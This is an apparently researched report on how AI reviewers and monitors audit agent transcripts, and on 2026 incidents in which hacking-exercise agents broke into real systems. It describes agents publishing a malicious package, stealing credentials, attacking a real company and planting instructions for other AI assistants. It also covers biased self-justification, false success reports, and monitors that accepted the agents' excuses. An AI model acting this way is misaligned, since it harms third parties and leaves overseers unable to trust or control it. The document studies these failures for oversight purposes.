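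This kind of search is easier than a search for misconduct because software can check whether a grader received the chain of thought, whereas a reviewer has to judge whether an agent was reckless. Finding out what the model learned from the mistake is much harder. OpenAI compared the scores of graders that could and could not see the reasoning, and tested whether the models' chains of thought had become less informative. It found no substantial effect.

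Redwood Research mostly agreed, and judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the added concern about deploying the affected models. Its remaining concern was effects too rare for these tests to detect. In the review's hypothetical example, a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader penalizes it only in those. Such attempts would make up 0.0015% of all attempts, or about 1 in 67,000. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently because of a multiplication error.) The model could learn to stop mentioning the wish while its chain of thought stayed just as informative in every other way, leaving less for later searches of its transcripts to find. OpenAI's staff told Redwood Research that they thought this unlikely but could not share their reasons.

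## How reliable AI reviewers are

Claude was the only reader of almost all the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's filter flagged. Anthropic's conclusion that there were only four incidents of that severity therefore depends on how often Claude misses one, a rate the company doesn't give. Other groups have measured AI reviewers on much smaller sets of transcripts. Their results range from nearly perfect to worse than a coin toss, depending on what the reviewer has to find and what it can see.

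### How a reviewer works

An AI reviewer is a language model given a transcript and instructions for judging it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built one to find out whether models had cheated in its tests. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the reviewer's prompt. The prompt starts from a rubric of written criteria for each known kind of cheating, with examples of what counts and what doesn't. An "other" category covers unexpected cheating. The prompt also includes the transcript and facts about the task, such as the official score and the intended solution.

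The model returns any categories that apply, each with a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. Three different models review each transcript, and CAISI reported a case if their average confidence was at least 5.

In the invented break-in from the first section, an agent that supposedly has no internet access logs in to a stranger's server. The reviewers in such a system would have to decide whether the agent reached a machine outside the sandbox.

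| Reviewer | Confidence | Evidence cited | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | Tool output, 14:02:34; tool call, 14:03:12 | The address does not begin with 10, and the login succeeded |
| B | 3 | Chain of thought, 14:03:10 | The server is part of the exercise |
| C | 2 | Instruction, 14:02:07 | There is no internet access, so the server must be simulated |

The average is 4.7, so the system does not report the break-in. Two reviewers repeated false statements from the transcript, and their low scores outweighed the score from the one that compared the addresses. For rare and serious incidents, an auditor might do better to read every transcript that any reviewer confidently flags, even though this produces more false alarms.

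AI reviewers can also miss evidence in long transcripts, because language models often overlook material in the middle of a long text. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by staff of the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI, METR and other organisations, recommends splitting long transcripts into chunks. It acknowledges that some questions, such as whether an agent contradicted itself, require the whole text. Splitting can also separate the login from the line that explains which addresses belong to the sandbox.

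AI reviewers can also fail in ways that a human reader would not. Some start doing the task in the transcript instead of grading the transcript, and others refuse to analyse the content. Similarly, when METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to study the Hugging Face break-in, the model's safeguards against hacking hindered the analysis until OpenAI provided access without them.

### Open tools

UK AISI (the AI Security Institute) worked with the software group Meridian Labs to develop Inspect Scout, an open-source program for running such reviews. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, the program can read transcripts from many agent systems, including Claude Code, and process thousands in parallel. Each check, called a "scanner", either searches for a text pattern or asks a language model a question. Scout can split long transcripts automatically and compare a scanner's answers with human labels.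 Meridian Labs suggests putting these labels in a file that lists each transcript's identifier and the correct answer.

A basic scanner takes only a few lines of code. In one Meridian Labs example, the prompt is a question about whether a conversation contains reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. The documentation warns that this is not a good prompt. CAISI's rubric, with its categories and counterexamples, is much closer to what an audit needs.

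Default settings can also affect what an audit finds. According to Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner*, Scout by default removes system messages (the standing instructions an agent receives before its task) and keeps the reasoning. If an agent broke a rule in its system message, the reviewer won't see that rule unless the auditor changes the setting.

Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, is another tool for analysing large numbers of transcripts. Dubois and colleagues credit its developers with reporting a flaw in AgentHarm, a benchmark that tests whether agents will carry out harmful requests. Error messages showed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the models that they were being tested.

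*Transect* (2026), a newer tool that builds on Scout, summarizes each run and links every label in the summary to the transcript passage it is based on. A person checking a report on a novel-length transcript can then go straight to that passage.

### Measured accuracy

The UK AI Security Institute's study of 6,390 hacking transcripts was an early demonstration of AI review, but it did not measure the reviewers' accuracy. According to the full write-up, the AI reviewers covered only a subset of the transcripts and read the agents' comments one message at a time, without the tool calls or chain of thought. The institute treated their results as accurate for readability.

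In the study, counting messages showed that about 30% of one model's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and that 95% of the model's messages in them were variations on "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The results sheet would have recorded these refusals as failures to solve the task.

CAISI's reviewers found real cheating. In the project's overview, Hamin and Edelman report that models succeeded by cheating in between 0.1% and 4.8% of logs, depending on the benchmark and the method. The highest rate came from tasks in which a model was supposed to exploit a particular flaw in a server but instead crashed it with a flood of requests or a similar attack. Hamin and Edelman present these rates as lower bounds, and CAISI did not publish its reviewers' recall or precision.

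CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with "overzealous" reviewers, such as ones that flag every internet search, and then removing the false positives. It also reports that telling reviewers the intended solution made them much more reliable on capture-the-flag tasks. Flags can be hidden in many odd places, so a reviewer that doesn't know the intended solution can mistake a legitimate one for cheating.

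The best published score is an F1 of 0.998 for detecting refusals, achieved on 400 samples by the scanner in Dubois and colleagues' guide. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. The guide names GPT-5 as the scanner's model in one sentence but attributes the score to Sonnet 4 in the next. Refusals are easy to detect because models usually state them openly.

Cheating is harder to detect. In *Terminal Wrench* (2026), GPT-5.4 gave each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of 2,352 honest runs, the model caught 82% of the runs that contained a hack. A 5% false positive rate is a common choice, and METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) also uses it.

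That rate is too high for a large audit because it would produce about 460,000 false alarms on the 9.2 million transcripts from Anthropic's filter. An audit of that size needs a false-alarm rate of one in 92,000, and a test with 2,352 honest runs is far too small to show whether a reviewer could reach it. A stricter threshold would also catch fewer than 82% of the hacks, so we can infer little from these benchmarks about the recall of a search on Anthropic's scale.

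*BenchShield* (2026) reports a much worse result. The reviewer had the task description, the transcript and the official outcome for what appear to be 40 cheating and 40 honest runs. Its majority vote over three attempts missed 65% of the cheats and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. The sample is small, but random guessing would have done better. The paper's explanation is that the transcript shows what an agent tried, but the grader's source code and the outcome record are needed to tell whether the trick affected the score.

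Reviewers also have trouble recognising when an agent claims a success it did not achieve. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested five models as reviewers, with many prompts, on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. It measured AUROC, the probability that a reviewer ranks a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. No combination of model and prompt scored above 0.65, and giving the best reviewer the full task specification did not help.

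The reviewers tended to treat a long series of actions as proof that the agent had finished the task, even if none of the actions had changed anything. They also rated agents that failed honestly as more likely to have failed than agents that falsely reported success. An audit that relied on such a reviewer would be most likely to overlook the runs in which the agent took the most actions.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) compares AI and human reviewers of agents that handle real customer transactions. The AI reviewers caught only about a fifth of the faults. The paper distinguishes faults visible in a single exchange from those that a reader can notice only by keeping track of earlier exchanges.

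*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found a similar difference when it compared three models with the majority verdict of three human annotators on 200 runs by coding agents. The models agreed well with the annotators on specific checks, such as whether the agent had damaged its environment. They did worse at judging whether the agent had followed its instructions, because this required tracking every action through a long log. Anthropic's incidents required the same kind of reading, since each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

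Stronger models may make some of these errors less often. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) reports that a more capable monitor is better at telling reward hacking from honest failure. But on tau2-bench, two models designed for extended reasoning did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the best score. Auditors therefore have to test a new reviewer on the question they want it to answer, because a better model may not be a better reviewer.

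### Errors in METR's investigation

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is the most detailed account of AI reviewers working on a real incident. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, often with large teams of helper agents, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR's investigators tried to check samples of this work, but the messages and reasoning were hard to interpret without a lot of context. The investigators therefore had to trust the agents to a substantial extent.

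Some of the errors were simple. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data when making an early figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another agent reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

The analysis agents also often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. During the attack, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and gave the change a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR had another analysis agent review the case, and that agent suggested the first account may have *overstated* the problem. It argued that other agents on the message board had approved the change, and that the attacking agent might have thought the repository's owner had approved it too.

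METR had no specific evidence that either analysis agent was deliberately misleading it. But a second reading made the account less accurate, which suggests that repeating a review with similar software is a weak check. The first error matters more to an audit, because an incident report that repeats the excuses of the agent that caused the incident may never reach a person.

The results also depended on how the criteria were worded. In one search, METR found that at least 20% of the agents had shown clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In earlier searches, which used looser criteria and also counted some other ways of manipulating the scorer, the figure was around 50%.

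METR could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol deliberately deceived it while acting as a reviewer. The model was one of the two that took part in the attack, and METR worried that reading about agents working together might make a reviewer more inclined to side with them. METR noticed no lies but was not confident that it would have noticed them.

Changing the prompts improved the analysis somewhat. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but nobody could have read all the transcripts in the six days available. The realistic alternative to an unreliable AI review was a much smaller human one, which would have missed most of the evidence.

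### Whether the reviewer should see the chain of thought

Anthropic's offline monitor flagged only about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, accepting the model's claims that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left only the user messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of them.

The run had almost 1,900 actions, so flagging even 1% of them would produce about 19 flags. Anthropic still expects that the monitor would have missed the incident, but does not explain how many flags a run needs before anyone looks at it. In an audit, 19 flags might justify a closer look if harmless hacking tests usually produce fewer.

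*Terminal Wrench* found the opposite effect. It tested the monitor on three versions of each run that contained a hack. The monitor caught 82% of the hacks with the agent's full reasoning, 62% with the reasoning rewritten to remove open references to hacking, and 44% with all the agent's comments removed. The false positive rate was 5% each time.

These results are compatible because agents differ in what they write. Some write openly that they are about to cheat, which makes the cheating easy for a reviewer to catch. Claude Mythos 5 instead wrote a mistaken or biased justification, which the reviewer accepted. In the internal research model's case, the monitor probably needed to see the model's reasoning to notice the break-in.

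The safest approach is to review each transcript twice, once with the chain of thought and once without, and to investigate if either review flags it. This roughly doubles the cost. If each review wrongly flags 1% of harmless transcripts, the two together will wrongly flag between 1% and 2%, depending on how often they flag the same transcripts.

A reviewer could also establish what happened from the actions and outputs before reading the agent's explanation. Anthropic ran an experiment that supports this order, showing separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 individual tool outputs from the incident without the preceding context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be probably from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion after only about 1 in 100 of its actions. In the middle of a long run, a model can apparently misread evidence that it would interpret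 correctly in isolation.

The agent's closing message is an unreliable guide to what the agent did. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) studied simulated banking agents in 3,120 episodes, 287 of which contained a violation of the bank's rules. In 26.1% of these, or about 75 episodes, two AI judges agreed that the agent had told the customer it had not taken an action it had just taken. A reviewer that read only the messages would have recorded these cases as correct refusals.

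### Backtests of new monitors

After the 2026 incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both ran backtests to see whether their newer monitors would have caught them. OpenAI concluded that its current monitoring of chains of thought would have detected the initial activity and paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems".

OpenAI describes this result in one sentence, without explaining which action would have triggered the page or how many false alarms the monitor produces. The page might also have come too late for the Modal customer. Agents first ran code in that customer's application about 44 hours before they first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers, so a page sent 30 hours before the Hugging Face breach would fit OpenAI's claim but come after the agents had run that code.

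OpenAI also tested auto-review, a feature of its coding product in which a second model checks an agent's riskier actions before they run. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

Anthropic published more detail and reported failures as well as successes. The table gives its results for the three break-ins it found in July.

| Monitor | Claude Mythos 5: malicious package | Claude Opus 4.7: attack on a company | Internal research model: break-in |
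|---|---|---|---|
| New live monitors | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Cyber classifiers | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Auto-mode classifier | 66% of actions denied | 55% of actions denied | 7% of actions denied |
| Offline monitor | About 1% of actions flagged; probably missed | About 50% of actions in the attack flagged; caught | Caught, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm |

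The cyber classifiers are filters that stop customers from using Claude for cyberattacks. Their perfect score overstates their reliability because they reacted to the instructions, which described a hacking exercise. They would also have stopped harmless hacking tests, so Anthropic does not use them in such tests. When the company scored only the models' actions, the classifiers flagged more than 40% of turns in each run, including many before the model had reached the internet.

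In the third case, the auto-mode classifier, which Claude Code uses to block dangerous actions, had the opposite problem and blocked too little. Anthropic suggests that this happened because the run resembled an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, and the classifier was instructed not to block intended exercises. The same exception in an audit reviewer's instructions could hide the incidents the audit is meant to find.

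Failures in a backtest are more informative than successes. If a monitor misses an incident that its designers know about, it will probably miss similar ones. A success may only mean that the designers built the monitor around that case. Anthropic built its new live monitors after the incidents, specifically to detect escapes from test environments. A fairer test would use incidents that the designers had never seen, such as another company's.

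Three cases are also too few to measure recall precisely. A monitor that catches all three could still have a recall as low as 37%, because a monitor with that recall would catch all three about 5% of the time. This calculation assumes that the three are a random sample of all incidents, but they are the ones that somebody found.

A good backtest would also include thousands of harmless runs from the same period and report the number of false alarms. Otherwise a monitor that flagged everything would pass. Even a correct alert helps only if someone acts on it, and the alert of 27 June was dismissed. OpenAI may well be right that its monitor would have paged the security team, but the team might still not have stopped the agents.

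### Testing and improving reviewers

The basic way to test a reviewer is to compare its judgments with people's. METR was using AI monitors without a reliable set of labelled examples to test them on, so it built one, described in *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025). MALT contains transcripts in which agents misbehaved without being asked to, others in which a prompt led them to misbehave, and harmless runs for comparison.

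Dubois and colleagues recommend that labellers not see the reviewer's verdict, which could influence their own. The sample should also include transcripts that the reviewer did not flag, or it cannot reveal missed incidents. If the auditor switches models, all these tests need repeating, because the new model may respond differently to the same instructions.

Human labels have limits too. *Misalignment classifiers* points out that a wrong answer could be an honest mistake by one agent and deception by another, even if the transcripts are identical. People can label actions more reliably than intentions, so "logged in to a machine outside the sandbox" is a better label than "tried to escape".

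An auditor may have too few real examples of a very rare incident and can plant artificial ones, either by editing a break-in into a copy of an ordinary transcript or by letting an agent attack a simulated company. If the auditor hides 50 planted break-ins among thousands of ordinary transcripts and the reviewer finds 40, the reviewer's recall on this kind of case is about 80%, though with only 50 cases the true value could easily be anywhere from 67% to 89%.

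Planted cases are useful only if they resemble the incidents the reviewer would otherwise miss. If the planted agent always admits what it is doing, the reviewer will score well and still miss a case like Claude Mythos 5's. Some of the planted transcripts should contain a persuasive but false explanation, such as a claim that the target is fictional. The set should also include harmless lookalikes, such as a login to a practice server that really is part of the exercise.

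HackBench, a test described in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), includes real and planted hacks in transcripts of agents doing AI research tasks. It numbers every command, and the reviewer has to list the ones that are part of the hack. This is stricter than asking for a yes or no, which a reviewer can get right for the wrong reason.

Using several reviewers helps most when they make different mistakes. If three reviewers each have a recall of 80% and their errors are independent, a majority vote would find about 90% of incidents, and accepting a flag from any of them would find about 99%. Real models are unlikely to do this well because they share weaknesses. All five models in the tau2-bench study had trouble recognising false successes, so a vote among them would probably have made the same mistake. Dubois and colleagues warn that models sometimes favour text from similar models, which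 is a reason to include a reviewer from a different developer. A reviewer that sees different evidence, such as the network log, may add more than another model reading the same transcript.

The easiest remedy is to require a reviewer to quote the passage behind its verdict. A simple program can then check that the passage exists, which catches invented evidence but not misreadings of real passages. In the PyPI incident, Claude Mythos 5 wrote, "This is a very elaborate simulated-internet environment", and a reviewer could quote that sentence accurately in support of the wrong verdict. An auditor can reduce this risk by requiring the quotation to come from a tool call or its output, not from the agent's reasoning.

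## Judging what a flagged transcript shows

A correct flag establishes that an agent did something it should not have done, but not why it did it or how worried the developer should be. In July 2026, Anthropic described its models' break-ins mainly as an operational failure. In September, after more work on the same transcripts, it concluded that the models had also been misaligned, meaning they had not behaved as their developer intended.

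### What happened in the four incidents

All four incidents took place in exercises that Irregular built. The prompts wrongly ruled out internet access and did not specify which systems were in scope.

In the PyPI case, Claude Mythos 5 read a document in the exercise suggesting that someone at the fictional company would regularly install a certain Python package. No such package existed on PyPI, so the model decided to publish a malicious one under that name and wait. It spent most of the session trying to open a PyPI account. It looked for a phone number to register an email address, and tried to use payment credentials and find cryptocurrency to buy one. Eventually it found a disposable email service PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen real systems ran the package, all probably belonging to security vendors that install new packages to check for malware. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials,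 and the model used them to get into the vendor's live database.

Claude Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against its intended target without finding the flag. It then came across a real company with almost the same name. In the most aggressive of the four runs, it downloaded users' email addresses, read their data and deleted an account, after noting in its reasoning that these were real users.

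The internal research model lost its target after 24 hours, when the test environment shut the machine down on schedule. It tested whether the internet it could reach was real and decided it was inside a sealed replica. It then broke into a neighbouring system, downloaded files and inserted a remote-control script. Late in the run it recognised a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped.

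In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it an IP address that clashed with another machine's. The model tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness stopped the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times. Between those attempts, it got into a stranger's machine, found a password in a file there, gained administrator access and read one person's personal information.

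### How the verdict changed

On 30 July Anthropic called the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The prompts had misinformed the models, which regularly described the real systems as simulated. The company was also reassured that its most recent model had stopped after identifying its target as real. Even then, Anthropic criticised how far Mythos 5 had gone.

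By 31 August Anthropic was blaming a failure of operational security and two faults in the models. In its full assessment on 9 September, it described these faults as biased reasoning, interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action, and recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

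In its September assessment, Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. It regards the faults as worse cases of problems it already knew about. It is most concerned about Mythos 5 and least concerned about the January model, which it has studied in less depth.

The distinction affects what the company has to fix. Closing an internet connection fixes an operational failure, but a reckless model will still behave recklessly in the next environment.

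### Reading the reasoning and asking questions

Anthropic mainly read what the models did alongside their chain of thought. Mythos 5 wrote at one point that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay", then convinced itself that the internet was simulated. In five places it responded to signs of a real network by noting that its next step would work either way. It wasn't weighing a harmful action in any of the five, so they suggest indifference to whether the network was real more than a decision to do harm.

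The four models did not all make the same mistake. The January model never called its surroundings simulated. It treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages and raised the possibility of an unrelated victim in only 1%.

A chain of thought can leave out things that influenced the model, so Anthropic also questioned the models. It cut a transcript off at a chosen point, inserted a question as if a person had interrupted the run, and collected many answers. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to the upload, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged possible real-world effects. The figure was about 15% by action 250 and close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400.

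The figure jumped back to about 40% after a compaction, in which a summary replaces the earlier part of a long run. The evidence about the internet had not become stronger at that point. The model's answers evidently depended on the text in front of it, so it is hard to say that it held one settled belief throughout the run.

Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more often when the question came as a private note that operators would not read (27% of answers, against 13% otherwise). When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was carrying on, it switched to saying that everything was certainly simulated in 56% of cases, and stopped or scaled back in 7%.

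The wording of a question can greatly change the answers. In 75% of answers, Opus 4.7 said it was authorised to attack the company. Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system, and the model answered every time that the authorisation did not. These answers show that Opus 4.7 could have worked out the right answer, but answers to such a pointed question are poor evidence of what the model had assumed during the attack.

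### Showing the evidence out of context

Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the tool outputs one at a time recognised far more of them as real than the model had during the incident. Anthropic found a smaller gap for the internal research model. Fresh copies judged 66% of the evidence from its testing period to be real, compared with 31% in the original run.

The gap does not prove bias by itself, because the copies had not read the prompt. An agent whose instructions rule out internet access has a good reason to doubt one realistic output. Suppose the prompt leaves it 1% sure that the internet is real, and that each realistic output is ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The probability rises to about 9% after one such output, 50% after two and 91% after three. Dismissing the first is reasonable, but dismissing hundreds is not. (A very good simulation would produce all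 of them, so they are not independent and a careful agent would change its mind more slowly than this.)

The comparison therefore shows that the models could recognise the evidence. Testing whether they weighed it unfairly requires an experiment that changes only the evidence in the run.

### Replaying the run with edited evidence

To resample a transcript, Anthropic edited it just before a key decision, let the model continue many times, and had an AI grader record what the model did. When a replay lasted several turns, another Claude model simulated the tool outputs, so no actions reached a real system.

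| Model | Edit | Result without the edit | Result with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Technical signs that the internet is real | About 45% acted outside the sandbox | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Reminder of the scope in the latest message | 0% stopped | 90% stopped |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | 0% stopped | 40% stopped |
| Opus 4.7 | Registration record of a years-old business | 69% engaged the real company | 67% |
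| Opus 4.7 | Banner stating that access is not permitted | 69% engaged | 23%, almost all only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | Operator's note forbidding access | 69% engaged | 0% |
| Internal research model | Real company's details replaced with fake ones | 5.5% stopped | 0% |
| Internal research model | Reasoning that begins by stating that the target is real | 5.5% stopped | 100% |

The first row is the strongest evidence against July's explanation. The added signs raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, yet it went ahead with the attack just as often. If a false belief had been the whole cause, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks. One line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped the original upload plan every time, although in 22% of replays the model looked for a simulated way to do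 the same thing.

Realism made no difference for Opus 4.7, since it already treated the company as real. It wrongly treated anything it could reach as permitted, and a clear rule about what it was allowed to do corrected this.

When replayed for up to ten actions from the point where it had decided to stop, the internal research model stopped in only 5.5% of runs. This undermines the reassurance Anthropic took in July from the model's original decision. If the model had the same independent chance of stopping in each further stretch of ten actions, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions were closely linked, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. A transcript records only one of many possible outcomes, so an auditor who reads only that transcript can mistake a lucky outcome for reliably good behavior.

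Resampling can also mislead, because the edited transcript still contains everything the model did before the edit, and a model tends to continue what it was already doing. The scope reminder's effect faded, which suggests that this tendency is strong. Some of the harmful behaviour in the replays may therefore come from the earlier text.

### Looking inside the model

Anthropic also examined activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. One tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns activations into a written description. Among 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the descriptions for 44 (19%) contained a signal that the surroundings were real. A second tool compares activations with those that usually precede a given word. It detected traces of words such as "probably" slightly more often in sentences about a simulation than in matched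 sentences (11.6% against 8.2% of positions).

Both results are consistent with the model having doubts that it did not write down, but they are weak evidence. The autoencoder can produce false descriptions, and its description of some answers as "building a justification for continuing" may be no more than an accurate summary of answers that argue for continuing. Anthropic treats the findings as inconclusive on their own and puts more trust in the chain of thought and the follow-up answers, mostly because researchers have more experience interpreting those.

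AI graders sorted most of the outputs in all these experiments, and Anthropic could not check every label. A grader that is consistently too strict affects both sides of a comparison, so the differences between conditions are more reliable than any single percentage.

### A misconfigured environment or a misaligned model

Some accounts still attribute the incidents to the environment. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* states that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out" and that the environment had accidentally given the model false information. This explanation is right about how the models got onto the internet. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

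The UK AI Security Institute's incident tests the other half of that account. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access, so an accidentally open connection can't explain what the models did. UK AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models and found unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. It also planted instructions meant to trick other people's AI coding assistants.

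Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that attack for the institute. They added up to 16 statements to the summary from which the model resumed work, each saying either that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise or that the internet was real. Once about four had been added, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with all 16, it kept attacking in all 25 replays. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to three in 25.

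This looks harder to stop than the behavior in Anthropic's replays, where the model gave up its upload plan after a one-line warning. The warning's position may explain much of the difference. Anthropic's was in the latest tool output, while the institute's statements were in a summary followed by up to 50 more turns. The institute also counted preparing an attack as continuing it.

Mythos 5 supported its wrong conclusion with poor arguments. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project as a sign that the maintainer was a planted character, though many human programmers keep such a file. In 12% it cited the date, 2026, though that was the correct date. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 such invalid arguments, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Less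 capable Claude models used them less often, so a lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. The researchers knew the right answer when they compiled the list, which may have made it harder for them to notice bad arguments for that answer.

Comparing models in the same situation can also separate the causes. In replays from the point where Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI upload, it held back on the next turn about 23% of the time, whereas Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 held back in every replay. The environment was identical, so the difference came from the model. Claude Mythos 5.1 also held back more often than Mythos 5 in all three transcripts that Anthropic replayed. Opus 5 was less consistent. It almost never held back in the internal research model's transcript, where Mythos 5 did so about 38% of the time.

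Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with early exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It released the other version, partly because staff found it more usable, and now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more of these exercises scored about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, and the released model scored 4.1. This suggests that a training decision contributed, though Anthropic has not identified a single root cause.

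Other parts of the environment mattered besides the open connection. When Anthropic gave the internal research model a working command for ending an impossible task, the model used it in every replay that started from the point where its target went down. The January model would have quit but couldn't, so I would attribute that case mostly to the faulty harness.

 The harness fault does not excuse the break-in, but a working exit would probably have prevented it.

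Mythos 5 bears more of the blame, because it continued despite evidence that should have stopped it. As a group, the incidents are best explained by both the test environments and the models' behaviour, since an open route made the harm possible and the models used it to attack. The two organisations with the most at stake have each accepted some blame. Anthropic found fault with its own models, and the institute said, as The Record reported, that its "evaluation design choices" had enabled the behaviour to some degree. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves.

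### Victims, transcripts and outside investigators

Victims need to hear about a break-in before anyone has determined its cause, because stolen passwords may still work. Anthropic contacted the third July victim later than the other two, and it gave the PyPI team technical details for tracing the package. It also notified the victim of the January incident once it found that case.

Publishing a transcript lets outsiders test the developer's interpretation. Anthropic released the PyPI transcript with light redactions but held back the others in July to protect the organisations affected. On 10 September the company corrected its figure for how long the malicious package had been available, from about 90 minutes to less than an hour. It also corrected a statement that the internal research model had penetrated several neighbouring systems; it had got into only one.

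An outside investigator can see material that is too sensitive to publish. By 9 September Anthropic had signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. In July Anthropic had also proposed letting METR run the models involved, which it would need to do for resampling.

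*Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic went further and gave METR researchers the same level of access to internal systems as employees. METR's terms were much narrower for its earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the company's August risk report, and Anthropic could veto or redact their review, though it made no redactions. The review assesses the risk report and is separate from the investigation of the four incidents.

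Anthropic and the institute each analysed the institute's case independently and discussed their findings. A few researchers on both sides read the unredacted transcripts, which the institute is also sharing with METR. A third party's reading is useful because the institute ran the test and Anthropic made the model, so each has a reason to prefer the explanation that blames the other.

### Reporting deadlines

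Under laws on AI incidents, the reporting period generally begins when a developer learns of an incident, however old it is. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. In the text that the state's legislature passed in 2025, the reporting period began once a developer knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred.

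The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The accompanying code of practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, requires a company to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware that its model was involved.

Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July. If each rule had applied, the deadline would have been 27 July in New York, 29 July in the EU and 8 August in California. But the four break-ins probably did not meet California's definition, which is narrow. It covers, for example, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

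A reporting deadline that starts at discovery gives companies no reason to look for incidents. A developer can avoid the deadline by never searching its archive, and a thorough search brings legal duties and bad publicity. But a deadline that starts when the incident happens would be worse. The report on the January incident would have been months overdue on the day Anthropic found it, and a company in that position would be tempted to keep quiet.

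A separate duty to search is the better remedy. California has taken a small step by requiring large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but it doesn't require them to reread old transcripts. A stronger rule could require searches at fixed intervals and offer leniency to companies that report what they find.

Such a rule would also have to define discovery. If an automatic flag counts, a scan that flags 9.2 million transcripts sets more deadlines than a company could meet, and companies will want filters that flag less. If only a person's confirmation counts, a company can avoid discovery by leaving flags unread. A time limit for reviewing serious flags would mostly prevent this.

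A short deadline doesn't leave enough time to work out why a model acted as it did. Anthropic's September assessment came 47 days after it found the first three incidents. An early report can reliably cover what the agent did, whom it affected and whether the route it used is closed, and a later report can cover the cause. The EU code allows for this because companies following it send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

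## Estimating the incidents a search missed

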